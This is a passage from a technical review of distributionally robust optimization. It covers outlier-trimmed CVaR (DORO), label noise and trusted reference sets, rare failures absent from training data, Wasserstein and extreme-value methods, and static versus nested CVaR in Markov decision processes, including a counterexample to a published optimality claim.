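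A small α probably did worse for two reasons. Zhai and colleagues trained on batches of 400, so the tail at α = 0.008 contained about three images, too few for a reliable gradient. Wrong labels would also dominate such a small tail. Zhai and colleagues suspect that about 0.5% of CelebA is noise, and those examples could fill more than 60% of the tail at α = 0.008 but only 2% at α = 0.25. A designer should therefore tune α instead of setting it to the smallest group's share of the data, and should probably start with a value many times larger than the suspected error rate.

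The noise estimate comes from a search over ε. At α = 0.2, worst-group accuracy rose until ε reached 0.005 and then fell. In a batch of 400, ε = 0.005 removes two images. Without trimming, CVaR at the same α had a worst-group accuracy of 49.9%, lower than ERM's. Trimming two images per batch raised CVaR's worst-group accuracy by 22 points. On COMPAS, the best settings were α = 0.5 and ε = 0.2. It is unlikely that a fifth of the COMPAS labels are wrong, so trimming there probably removed mostly unpredictable cases.

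### Choosing a model without group labels

DORO does not use group labels in training, but Zhai and colleagues used them to select the models in the table, by worst-group accuracy on a validation set. They also tried three selection rules that need no group labels. Worst-group test accuracy on CelebA, in per cent, was as follows, with α = 0.2 for CVaR and CVaR-DORO:

| Rule for choosing the model | ERM | CVaR | CVaR-DORO |
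|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-group accuracy | 53.9 | 49.9 | 72.2 |
| Highest average accuracy | 45.8 | 39.3 | 45.4 |
| Lowest CVaR | 44.8 | 38.7 | 39.8 |
| Lowest DORO objective | 44.5 | 38.8 | 41.3 |

Without group labels for model selection, DORO's advantage over ERM disappears. CVaR is only an upper bound on the group losses, so the model with the lowest CVaR need not have the lowest worst-group loss. Selecting by accuracy on the tail doesn't help either, because it favors the same model as average accuracy. Zhai and colleagues point out that no selection rule can be provably better than average accuracy without assumptions about the groups. For any rule, there are possible groups for which it selects a model no better than the most accurate one. Their comparison did not include worst-class accuracy, the rule that Yang and colleagues recommend.

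DORO has strong competitors if a designer has a validation set with group labels. *Just Train Twice* reached 81.1% on CelebA using such a set, although its groups and networks differed from DORO's.

The outlook is somewhat better in survival analysis, where a model predicts how long patients will live. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) extends DORO to losses that depend on comparisons between patients. In a simulation with an 8% minority group and 2% outliers, models were scored on how often they correctly ranked two patients' survival, where 0.5 is chance. The worst group's score was about 0.55 for a standard model and close to 0.70 for the new method with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05. Without trimming, the score fluctuated widely during training.

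Kim and colleagues used real patient data with artificial outliers and chose settings by the tail loss on a validation set without group labels. For linear models of breast-cancer survival, the worst group's score rose from 0.50 to 0.61. On a second dataset, the score rose only from 0.62 to 0.63, well within the variation between runs, and the average fit got worse. Choosing settings by tail loss can therefore work, but the CelebA results show that it isn't reliable.

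### When trimming removes real failures

DORO may trim the very examples it should protect. A group that makes up a fraction p of the data can lose up to ε/p of its members to trimming. For the blond men in CelebA, that limit is 59% at ε = 0.005 and 100% at ε = 0.01. In the search over ε, light trimming helped the worst group, which suggests that the share actually trimmed was smaller. Accuracy then fell at larger ε, as one would expect if heavier trimming removed valid examples.

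DORO's result can depend sharply on ε, as in the example of the 100 identical defendants, whose true risk of reoffending is 10%. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, DORO sets aside five of the ten people who reoffended, and the best prediction is still 50%. With ε = 0.1, it can set aside all ten, and the best prediction is then zero.

Zhai and colleagues use a choice between two models to prove that no algorithm can avoid this problem using the training data alone. Suppose model A has a loss of 10 on 1% of the data and zero on the rest, while model B has a loss of 1 on everything. If the large losses are real failures, A's CVaR at α = 0.05 is 10/5 = 2 and B's is 1, so B is better. If they come from outliers, A's true loss is zero, so A is better. The training data are identical in both cases, so any method will choose wrongly in one of them.

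DORO with ε = 0.01 always chooses A, even if the loss on the 1% is 1,000 and A's CVaR is therefore 200. The theoretical guarantees don't cover such cases, because they assume a limit on how heavy the tail of the clean losses can be. Yet these cases matter most for a system whose rare failures are catastrophic. *Robust Learning via Nested Distributionally Robust Optimization* also warns that existing methods may mistake unusual but valid examples for harmful ones.

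Two recent papers prove guarantees under other assumptions. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, treat corruption of the training data and later changes in the test data as separate problems. They argue that CVaR and similar objectives can amplify outliers, and instead use a Wasserstein ball, which limits how far data points can move on average. Their algorithm's error is on the order of √ε for linear models with suitable convex losses and clean inputs of bounded covariance. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, prove that a group DRO algorithm can come within a constant factor of the optimum under arbitrary label noise, but only for a single neuron. Neither result covers the deep networks in Zhai and colleagues' experiments.

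### Telling wrong labels from hard examples

A model's predictions throughout training contain more information than its current loss, but researchers disagree about how to interpret them. According to *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026), predictions for mislabeled images persistently disagree with the given label, while those for hard but correctly labeled images show a mixed pattern. *D2ACE* (2026) assumes nearly the opposite, that predictions for noisy examples flip often and those for hard examples stay wrong for long periods. It therefore prioritizes examples that stay wrong, which are the most likely to be mislabeled according to the first paper.

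*LiLAW* (2025) suggests that persistent disagreement between the network and the given label is the better sign of a mislabeled example, at least when errors are random. In its experiment, half the labels in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, were flipped, and various scores were tested on how often they ranked a mislabeled image above a correctly labeled one. A score based on how far the network rates another label above the given one did so 97% of the time after three epochs. A score that counts how often the network's prediction changes from correct to incorrect was no better than chance at that point and reached only 58% after ten epochs. Real annotators probably make more mistakes on ambiguous images, and those mistakes would be harder to detect.

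Hard examples can also be correctly labeled. In preference tuning of language models, *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found that flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of examples did not fix the drop in performance those examples caused.

### Using a small set of trusted examples

Knowing the groups does not protect DRO from wrong labels. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped training labels at random and compared group DRO with their own method, POTER. Worst-group accuracy, in per cent, was as follows:

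| Labels flipped | Waterbirds, group DRO | Waterbirds, POTER | CelebA, group DRO | CelebA, POTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6 | 90.9 | 89.3 | 90.4 |
| 10% | 72.9 | 89.4 | 66.9 | 87.6 |
| 20% | 54.3 | 87.9 | 59.5 | 82.8 |
| 30% | 52.2 | 85.3 | 54.8 | 78.2 |

Mislabeled examples from a large group can outnumber the real members of a small one. The Waterbirds training set has about 3,500 images of landbirds on land. If the groups follow the recorded labels, flipping 10% of those labels moves about 350 landbirds into the "waterbird on land" group, which has only about 50 real waterbirds. Group DRO would then give extra weight to a group made up mostly of mislabeled images.

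POTER weights training images by their similarity to a reference set instead of by their loss. It builds this set mainly from the minority groups in a small validation set with correct labels and known groups. It then compares each training image with the reference images that have the same label, using features from a pretrained network, and gives closer matches more weight. Neither a landbird mislabeled as a waterbird nor a typical waterbird on water matches the reference waterbirds well, so both get little weight.

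The approach also helps when the label errors are concentrated in the minority groups. When Jo and colleagues raised the error rate in those groups from 10% to 60% on Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of a method that corrects labels by comparing neighboring examples fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. At 60%, most of the labels in those groups are wrong, so an example's neighbors are likely to be mislabeled too. POTER still reached 78.3% at that error rate.

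*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports a similar result for another method that uses a small, trusted set with group labels. The method's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the labels outside that set were wrong, because it gave nearly all the mislabeled minority examples weights close to zero. The paper recommends spending a limited annotation budget on the quality of the trusted set. Such a set can identify valid rare cases only if it contains similar ones. Jo and colleagues leave open what happens when the set contains no examples from a group.

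## Failures missing from the training sample

A trusted reference set can't help with a kind of case it doesn't contain, and neither can the training data as a whole. CVaR multiplies each example's weight by at most 1/α, so an outcome that never occurs in the sample keeps a weight of zero at any α. Chi-square and KL balls also leave its weight at zero, so none of these objectives gives a model direct information about a failure that has yet to happen.

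### One failure in a million

If a system fails on one input in a million and its designer has 100,000 independent training examples, the probability that none of them shows the failure is (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 90%. When none does, the failure adds nothing to either an ERM or a CVaR objective. The designer would need about 3 million examples for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

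Even if the designer could compute CVaR on the true distribution, the failure would have little effect on the objective. At α = 0.01, CVaR raises the failure's weight a hundredfold, from 0.000001 to 0.0001, so a loss of L contributes 0.0001·L. If a classifier gives the right label a probability of one in ten billion, its log loss is about 23, which contributes only 0.0023. The contribution reaches 1 only when L is 10,000. A designer who wants CVaR to account for a catastrophe therefore needs a loss that reflects the damage, unlike the usual classification loss.

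About one sample in ten contains the failure and overweights it. A single occurrence makes up 1/100,000 of the sample, ten times the true rate, and contributes 0.001·L to CVaR at α = 0.01.

A smaller α gives the failure more weight but leaves fewer examples in the tail:

| Tail level α | Tail examples out of 100,000 | Failure's contribution to the true CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.0001·L |
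| 0.001 | 100 | 0.001·L |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 0.01·L |
| 0.00001 | 1 | 0.1·L |
| 0.000001 | 0.1 | L |

In the last two rows, the sample's CVaR equals its largest loss. If the failure isn't in the sample, that loss comes from some other example.

The shortage is common in reinforcement learning, where each training step may use only a few thousand runs. Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, simulated 2,000 runs per step with α = 0.002, which left four runs in the tail. With a simulator, one can sometimes make rare events more frequent and correct for this afterwards, a technique called importance sampling. But Davar and colleagues point out that this requires knowing which changes to the simulated conditions make failure more likely.

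### Which divergence balls are limited to the sample

Suppose a distribution Q puts a share m of its weight on a point whose original weight is w. The ratio r is m/w, and the point adds ½ · w · (m/w − 1)² to the chi-square divergence. With m = 0.01 and w = 0.00001, this term is about 5. If m stays fixed while w shrinks to zero, the term grows without limit, so no distribution in a chi-square ball of finite radius can put any weight on a point outside the sample. The KL divergence also grows without limit, but more slowly.

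Balls based on some other divergences can put weight on points outside the sample. According to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), these include total variation, the reversed KL divergence (also called Burg entropy) and the reversed chi-square divergence. Total variation measures the share of weight that has moved, so moving 1% of it gives a distance of 0.01 wherever it goes. With Burg entropy, as *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) notes, the amount that can move to a set of outcomes depends on the radius, not on how extreme those outcomes are. Researchers often add a rule that confines these balls to the sample, because the worst case is then much easier to compute.

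### Contamination sets

Without that rule, the worst case depends on outcomes for which there are no data. The simplest set of this kind comes from Huber's contamination model in robust statistics. It contains every distribution of the form (1 − ε)P + εR, where P is the reference distribution and R can be anything at all. *DORO* used the same model for outliers in the training data, but here the contamination represents new cases that the system may meet after training. The worst case puts all of R on the outcome with the highest loss, so it equals

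(1 − ε) · (average loss under P) + ε · (highest possible loss).

If losses have no upper limit, the worst case is infinite for every model, so it can't be used to rank them. Assuming a limit makes the worst case finite, but the limit may then account for most of it. For the ten losses from the first section, with ε = 0.1 and an assumed maximum of 1,000, the worst case is 0.9 · 0.92 + 0.1 · 1,000 ≈ 100.8. If every candidate model reaches the same maximum somewhere, the second term is the same for all of them, and the objective selects the same model as ERM. This happens whenever the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, unless some model never makes an error.

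*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) relates this set to CVaR. Contamination adds a fraction ε of arbitrary new cases. Deleting a fraction ε of the existing cases, starting with the lowest losses, instead gives CVaR at α = 1 − ε. A total variation ball allows both changes, so its worst case moves a fraction ε of the weight from the lowest losses to the highest possible loss.

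Chen and colleagues keep the worst case finite by learning a bounded region, the "bulk", that very probably holds nearly all of the true distribution. Contamination can fall anywhere inside the bulk, and an assumption about the distribution's moments limits the contribution from outside it. They report that their method outperforms standard DRO methods on new data in an inventory problem, house-price prediction and CivilComments.

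The bulk doesn't solve the problem of one-in-a-million failures, though. To certify how much of the distribution the bulk holds, the method sets aside m examples and subtracts a margin of √(log(2/δ)/(2m)), where δ is the accepted probability of error. With m = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.6%, so the method can't guarantee that the bulk holds more than 99.4% of the distribution. A one-in-a-million failure could easily lie outside it. Reducing the margin to one in a million would take about 1.8 trillion examples. Protection against such a failure would depend on the moment assumption, which 50,000 examples can't verify that far into the tail.

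### Wasserstein balls and adversarial training

A Wasserstein ball also includes distributions that put weight on points outside the training sample, but it limits how far the weight can move on average. In its simplest form, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that the weight of one must move to match the other. A small share of the weight can therefore still move very far. With a radius of 0.01, every example can move by 0.01, or 1% of them by 1, or one in 10,000 by 100. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) notes that a ball of any positive radius includes distributions that give some probability to any outcome.

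A failure with a loss of L at a distance of 100 could thus contribute about 0.0001·L even if nothing like it is in the sample, which is as much as the one-in-a-million failure contributes to the true CVaR at α = 0.01. This weight depends on the distance, not on how often the failure happens. The worst-case average is never higher than the ordinary average plus the radius times the steepest slope of the loss. For logistic regression, the worst-case average equals this bound, according to *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, so DRO amounts to ERM with a penalty on steep models.

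For neural networks, the exact worst case is usually too hard to compute. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the fixed radius with a price γ on movement. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Draw a training example z₀.
2. Starting from z₀, use gradient ascent to look for the point z that maximizes ℓ(θ; z) − γ · c(z, z₀), where c is the cost of moving from z₀ to z.
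3. Take an ordinary gradient step on θ to lower the loss at z.

In their experiments, c is the squared distance between the two inputs, or infinite if the labels differ. Suppose γ = 5, and some failure has a loss 20 higher than the original example's. The added loss exceeds the penalty for moving there only if 5 times the squared distance is less than 20, so the failure has to lie within a distance of 2. Gradient ascent also has to find it. Because gradient ascent follows the slope of the loss, it can miss a failure with no slope leading to it. The theory covers smooth losses and a γ high enough that the quantity in step 2 has a single peak. A sudden, steep rise in the loss violates those conditions or requires such a high γ that the examples hardly move.

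The method assumes that the right answer stays the same when the input changes, and that distance reflects which changes are plausible. Both assumptions are reasonable for faint noise in a photograph. But replacing the water behind a waterbird with land changes most of the pixels, so the new image is far from the original in pixel distance, even though it is the kind of image a Waterbirds classifier gets wrong.

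Sinha and colleagues also derived a certificate that bounds the expected loss under any distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the true one. With high probability, this loss is at most γρ, plus the average of the maximized quantity over the training examples, plus an error term that shrinks with the sample size. They concede that the certificate may be too loose for security-critical uses. It also bounds only the average loss, so a model can satisfy it and still fail on sufficiently rare inputs.

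On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their network and those they trained with other adversarial methods all classified at least 99% of ordinary test images correctly. When an attacker altered the test images, all of these networks beat ERM. Theirs did best against small changes but worse than the other adversarial methods against large ones. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM.

### Extrapolating from large losses to larger ones

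Extreme-value methods make no attempt to construct new cases. They fit a curve to the large losses in the sample and extend it to losses larger than any observed. Davar and colleagues use the standard version, called peaks over threshold:

1. Choose a threshold u that is high but that many of the sample's losses still exceed.
2. Subtract u from each loss above it, which gives the excesses.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses. It has a scale σ and a shape ξ, and a larger ξ means a heavier tail.
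4. Calculate CVaR from the fitted curve.

For ξ below 1 and not equal to zero, the formula in the last step is

CVaR at level α ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) · [1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ],

where s is the fraction of losses above u divided by α. The justification is a theorem that holds for a wide class of distributions. As the threshold rises, the distribution of the excesses approaches a generalized Pareto distribution.

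The result can depend heavily on ξ. If 5% of losses are above u = 10 and σ is 2, the formula gives these values:

| Shape ξ | CVaR at α = 0.001 | CVaR at α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27 | 109 |
| 0.4 | 45 | 637 |
| 0.6 | 94 | 5,505 |

The highest estimate is about three and a half times the lowest at α = 0.001 and 50 times the lowest at one in a million. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) identifies two sources of error: the mismatch between the fitted curve and the true tail, and bias in the fitted parameters. A higher threshold reduces the mismatch but leaves fewer excesses to fit.

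Extrapolation makes better use of scarce data. In the simulations with four tail runs per step, Davar and colleagues considered thresholds with 40 to 420 losses above them. Their method approached the best policy faster than ordinary CVaR training did, and its advantage grew as the tail became heavier. However, the simulated losses exactly followed a generalized Pareto distribution, the one the method fits, and the policies had only one parameter.

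Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, extended the method to neural networks. They trained two networks to hedge an option, which means trading a stock so that the gains offset what the option's seller may have to pay out. In their simulated market, the stock occasionally jumps upwards, which makes the payout very large. Both networks minimized CVaR at α = 0.001, one using the ordinary estimate and the other the extreme-value estimate. The table gives their hedging errors on new price paths, with losses shown as positive.

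| | Ordinary CVaR | Extreme-value CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| All paths: mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| All paths: 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Paths with the largest 0.1% of payouts: mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Paths with the largest 0.1% of payouts: maximum | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The difference on extreme paths persisted when Pérez Mendoza and Godin varied the number of training paths from 50,000 to 400,000. They caution that this difference doesn't imply an equal reduction in overall risk. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the two methods ended with similar CVaRs on validation paths. The simulator also generated jumps during training, so the extreme paths were rare but not a new kind of event.

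DRO can add a margin for error to the extrapolated tail. *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals* (Deo, 2025) shows that the usual uncertainty sets can make this margin far too large. As α approaches zero, the worst-case CVaR over a Wasserstein ball around a heavy-tailed distribution grows roughly as a power of the original CVaR. If that power were 2, a CVaR of 100 would become about 10,000. With a chi-square ball around such a distribution, the worst-case CVaR also grows at least as fast as the original raised to some power greater than 1.

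Deo instead estimates the tail at a moderate level, extrapolates to the extreme one, and takes the worst case over a ball that excludes heavier tails. With 100,000 losses, one could estimate the tail from the largest 100 and extrapolate to α = 0.000001. For heavy tails, Deo proves that the ratio of the logarithm of the worst-case CVaR to that of the true CVaR approaches 1. This rules out the inflation by a power, but the worst-case CVaR could still be twice the true one at every level.

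All these methods assume that unseen losses continue the pattern of the large losses already observed. That may be reasonable for floods or market crashes, which come in all sizes. But a software fault that has never been triggered doesn't affect the moderately large losses, so no curve fitted to them can predict it. The gradient also comes only from losses in the sample, so extrapolation can give those losses more weight but can't add new inputs to the training data.

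### Whether hard cases teach a model about unseen ones

The limits above apply to the training objective, but a model can do better than its objective guarantees. All machine learning relies on generalizing to unseen inputs. A driving system that has learned to handle snow and darkness separately might also handle snow at night. If the hardest cases in the sample require skills that unseen cases also need, training with CVaR could reduce failures on those unseen cases, even though the objective gives them no weight.

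The MNIST experiment offers some support. The network resisted attacks on test images it had never seen, and Sinha and colleagues proved that the robustness measured on the training set carries over to new data from the same distribution. Their network also resisted attacks based on a different measure of distance from the one used in training. But these attacks all made small changes to familiar digits, and the network was relatively weak against large changes, which suggests that the benefit has a limited range.

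Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds images that included no birds on the "wrong" background. The network did well on images with grey backgrounds, so it had learned to recognize the birds without seeing the missing combinations. But it did badly on ordinary images, because nothing in its training data had penalized it for relying on the background.

Neither experiment tests whether CVaR helps with a kind of failure that is missing from the training data. To find out, researchers could withhold one known type of failure, train one model with ERM and another with CVaR on the remaining data, and compare them on the withheld type. If CVaR doesn't help, a designer has to find examples of the failure before training, which is why some researchers forecast or search for rare failures in language models.

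## Risk over many steps: CVaR of the total return or CVaR at every step

Unlike a classifier, an agent sees how some of its risks turn out while it is still acting, so the worst 5% of outcomes as seen from the start can differ from the worst 5% as seen from halfway through. A plan that has the lowest CVaR at the start may no longer have it later, even if the agent knows the probability of every possible failure.

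The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent is in some state and chooses an action. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the cost or reward, regardless of how the agent reached its current state. To minimize the average total cost, the agent therefore needs to know only its current state (and, if the run has a fixed length, how many steps remain). If the goal is to minimize the CVaR of the total cost, the best action can also depend on what has happened so far.

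### One choice seen from two points in time

Let C₀, C₁, …, C_T be the costs at successive steps, and write CVaR_α for CVaR at tail level α. Static CVaR applies the measure once, to the total cost:

CVaR_α[C₀ + C₁ + … + C_T].

Nested CVaR applies it afresh at every step, to the cost of that step plus the CVaR of what follows:

CVaR_α[C₀ + CVaR_α[C₁ + CVaR_α[C₂ + …]]],

where each inner CVaR depends on the state that the agent has reached by then.

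Suppose that α = 0.1. With a probability of 0.9, nothing goes wrong and the cost is 0. Otherwise, the agent must choose between a sure cost of 5 and a gamble that costs 10 with a probability of 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The two plans compare as follows:

| | Sure cost | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Static CVaR, from the start | 5 | 2 |
| CVaR on reaching the choice | 5 | 10 |
| Nested CVaR, from the start | 5 | 10 |

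If the agent plans to accept the sure cost, the worst 10% of runs all cost 5, so CVaR is 5. If it plans to gamble, 2% of runs cost 10 and the other 8% in the tail cost nothing, so CVaR is 0.02 · 10/0.1 = 2. The gamble is therefore better when evaluated at the start. But once the agent reaches the choice, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes all cost 10, so the sure cost has the lower CVaR. An agent that recalculates at this point will abandon its original plan, which is called time inconsistency.

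Nested CVaR favors the sure cost from the start, because its first calculation already uses the values that the agent will assign later. The agent therefore never has a reason to change its plan. However, this plan has a higher average cost than the gamble, which costs 2 on average, and a higher static CVaR.

### Why nesting restores consistency

*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) formally defines time consistency. Suppose two plans cost the same now, and plan A is no riskier than plan B from the next step on, whatever happens in between. A time-consistent measure must then rate A no riskier than B now. Static CVaR breaks this rule in the example because it ranks the gamble first, even though the two plans are equal if nothing goes wrong and the sure cost has the lower CVaR if something does. The paper also restates a theorem that,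 under some basic conditions, every time-consistent measure can be written recursively by applying a one-step measure to the value of what follows, as in nested CVaR.

Consistency also makes dynamic programming possible. This method works backward from the last step, finding the best action and its value in each state. It requires that improving a later decision never makes an earlier position worse. Nested CVaR meets this requirement, so the agent can plan with one small calculation per state and step. With static CVaR, the same procedure would choose the sure cost in the example and miss the better plan.

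### How caution compounds

Static CVaR lets an outcome's weight grow by a factor of at most 1/α over the whole run. Nested CVaR applies that limit at each step, so over n steps the weight can grow by a factor of up to (1/α)ⁿ. In the example, the gamble's loss of 10 has a probability of 0.02, which static CVaR raises tenfold to a weight of 0.2 and nested CVaR raises fiftyfold to a weight of 1.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives a more extreme case. An agent can accept a sure loss of 4 or take a path that usually gains 2 but loses 5 if four unlucky events happen in a row, each with a probability of 10%. The loss of 5 has a probability of 1 in 10,000. At α = 0.1, each unlucky event makes up the entire worst 10% of outcomes at its step, so nested CVaR treats the loss of 5 as certain and the agent takes the sure loss of 4. The loss of 5 contributes only 0.005 to the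 static CVaR.

The result also depends on how many steps the task has. In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), Gagne and Dayan study a game in which the agent gains 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 1 otherwise in each round. Longer games look better under static CVaR, because the gains accumulate and long losing streaks are rare. Under nested CVaR with α below 0.2, longer games look worse. For ten rounds at α = 0.1, the average total is 8 and the static CVaR is 4.3. The nested CVaR is −10, as if the agent were sure to lose all ten rounds, although the probability of that is only one in ten billion.

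But static CVaR can be more cautious than nested CVaR. In another of their examples, an agent earns a reward of 1 if it survives a series of steps, each with a 5% chance of ending the run. At α = 0.1, nested CVaR raises this chance to 50%, so the reward is worth 0.25 from two steps away. Under static CVaR, the same reward is worth only 0.025, because the 9.75% of runs that fail make up almost all of the worst 10%. Static CVaR can multiply the probability of a whole run by at most 10. It lowers the weight of runs that survive the first step, so it can multiply their chance of failing at the second step by 19 without exceeding that cap. Nested CVaR can multiply the chance of failure by at most 10 at each step. A designer therefore can't treat nested CVaR as a conservative estimate of static CVaR.

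### Fixed, precommitted and nested agents

Gagne and Dayan distinguish three ways of using CVaR in sequential decisions. A fixed agent applies CVaR at the same α to the whole remaining return at each decision. This is the agent that abandons its plan to gamble. Some agents that learn the whole distribution of returns choose actions this way. A precommitted agent minimizes static CVaR from the start and keeps to the resulting plan, while a nested agent uses nested CVaR. At α = 1 all three minimize the average cost, and as α approaches zero all three guard against the worst possible outcome, so they differ only for α between 0 and 1.

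We can also describe the precommitted agent as changing its α after each step. It multiplies α by the factor the worst case applies to the probability of the state it has reached. In the choice example, the worst case puts all its weight on the 10% of runs in which something goes wrong, so in those runs the factor is 10 and α rises from 0.1 to 1. CVaR at that level is the ordinary average, so the agent prefers the gamble, as planned. Good luck lowers α, as in the survival example, where getting through the first step reduces it from 0.1 to about 0.053.

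A precommitted agent thus takes more risks after bad luck and fewer after good luck. In Gagne and Dayan's simulation of a map with a lava pit, the precommitted agent passed close to the pit at first and then kept further away. They describe this as the reverse of the "house money" effect, in which gamblers who are ahead take more risks.

In a second simulation, all three agents behave differently. The agent starts in the top left corner of a grid. It gains 3 if it reaches the goal on the right, loses 2 if it gives up and leaves on the left, and loses 15 if it falls off the bottom. Any move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often as moves to the left. At α = 0.18, the nested agent gives up immediately. The fixed agent heads for the goal but turns back if it slips to a lower row. The precommitted agent heads for the goal from every position, even in the bottom row, although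 it would give up if it had started there with the same α.

### Adding the running cost to the state

Dynamic programming can still solve the static problem if the state contains more information. One method starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimum formula. With C as the total cost, the lowest static CVaR is

min over η of { η + (1/α) · min over policies of E[(C − η)₊] }.

For any fixed η, the inner problem is to minimize an average, which dynamic programming can do. The penalty (C − η)₊ depends on the total cost, so the agent has to keep track of what it has paid so far. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that the current state and this running cost are all that an optimal policy needs. The method has three steps:

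1. Choose a value of η.
2. Work backwards through every combination of state and running cost to find the policy with the lowest expected excess over η.
3. Repeat for other values of η, and keep the policy for which the whole expression is lowest.

In the choice example, at η = 0, the gamble has an expected excess of 0.02 · 10 = 0.2 and the sure cost has an expected excess of 0.1 · 5 = 0.5, so the gamble is better and the expression equals 0 + 0.2/0.1 = 2. At η = 5, the sure cost is better because it has no excess, but the expression equals 5. The method therefore selects η = 0 and the gamble, which give the lower value. Because η stays the same throughout the run, an agent that reaches the choice still compares expected excesses over η = 0 and prefers to gamble.

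The method requires a large calculation because the running cost can take any value, with no natural upper limit, even if the original problem has only a few states. Many researchers therefore regard the method as inefficient in practice. Policy-gradient methods avoid the table of states by adjusting a policy's parameters directly, but they may find only a local optimum.

### Adding the risk level to the state

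The other method adds the agent's current α to the state instead. The worst 10% of all runs must consist of some fraction of the runs through each possible next state, and these will be the worst runs from that state. Pflug and Pichler turned this observation into a decomposition theorem. For a fixed policy, with Z as the total cost from the next step on,

CVaR_α[Z] = max over ξ of Σ P(x′) · ξ(x′) · CVaR_{α·ξ(x′)}[Z | x′].

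The sum is over next states x′, each reached with probability P(x′). The weights ξ(x′) lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1 under P. The new level, α · ξ(x′), is the fraction of the runs through x′ that belong to the overall tail. For the gamble, a weight of 10 on the bad branch gives 0.1 · 10 · CVaR₁ = 2, which is the static CVaR.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, used this theorem to search for a policy. They defined a value V(x, y) for every state x and level y, and proposed the equation

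V(x, y) = min over a of { C(x, a) + γ · max over ξ of Σ P(x′ | x, a) · ξ(x′) · V(x′, y · ξ(x′)) },

where a is an action, C(x, a) is its immediate cost and γ is a discount factor below 1. Since y always lies between 0 and 1, a computer can store V at a modest number of levels and interpolate between them. Chow and colleagues tried the method on path planning in a grid with thousands of states. They claimed to have proved that it finds an optimal policy, and that a single calculation does so for every starting level. Many later papers adopted it, and Gagne and Dayan used it to compute the precommitted policies in their grid.

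### Where the risk-level method goes wrong

The optimality claim is false. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with a single decision. Outcomes are returns, so higher values are better, and α is 0.5. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. State 2 always returns 10. In state 1, the agent can take a safe action that returns 0, or a risky one that returns −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 otherwise.

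With the safe action, half of the runs return 0 and half return 10, so the CVaR is 0. With the risky action, the worst half of the runs is made up of the 20% of all runs that return −50 and another 30% that return 10, so the CVaR is (0.2 · (−50) + 0.3 · 10)/0.5 = −14. So the best possible CVaR is 0, but the method of Chow and colleagues gives 4.

For returns, the decomposition theorem takes the minimum over weights, as if an adversary chose the worst case. Let w be the share of the total weight that the adversary puts on state 1. In this example, w also happens to equal the agent's new risk level there. The values of the two actions depend on w:

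| Weight on state 1 | Safe action | Risky action | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | −14 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 22 | 22 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A real agent must choose one action, and its CVaR is the lowest value in that action's column, 0 or −14. The dynamic program chooses the better action separately for each w, as if the agent could see the adversary's choice before acting. The adversary then can't reduce the value below 4. In general, the maximum over policies of the minimum over weights can be smaller than the minimum over weights of the maximum over policies, but Chow and colleagues had assumed that the two were equal.

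A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help, because the error is in the equation. At w = 0.6 the two actions are tied, so the method might select the risky one, whose CVaR is −14. Hau and colleagues list several later algorithms with the same flaw and note that it also affects applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles. The policies in Gagne and Dayan's grid may also not be exactly optimal. The decomposition theorem is still correct for a fixed policy, and methods that track the running cost don't have this problem.

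VaR's decomposition takes a maximum over risk levels, while CVaR's takes a minimum. Swapping that maximum with the maximum over policies doesn't change the result. Hau and colleagues prove that a dynamic program over risk levels is exact for VaR, so in this respect VaR is easier to optimize than CVaR.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace the failure to how the method evaluates policies. In the counterexample, the method's policy takes the risky action in state 1 if the level there is above 0.6 and the safe action otherwise. Suppose the agent arrives there with a level of 0.6 and so takes the safe action. The true worst case for its returns puts all the weight on state 1, which gives a CVaR of 0. But that weight would correspond to a level of 1 in state 1, at which the policy takes the risky action. The method's evaluation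 therefore never combines the safe action with that weight, and it gives the policy a value of 4 instead of 0.

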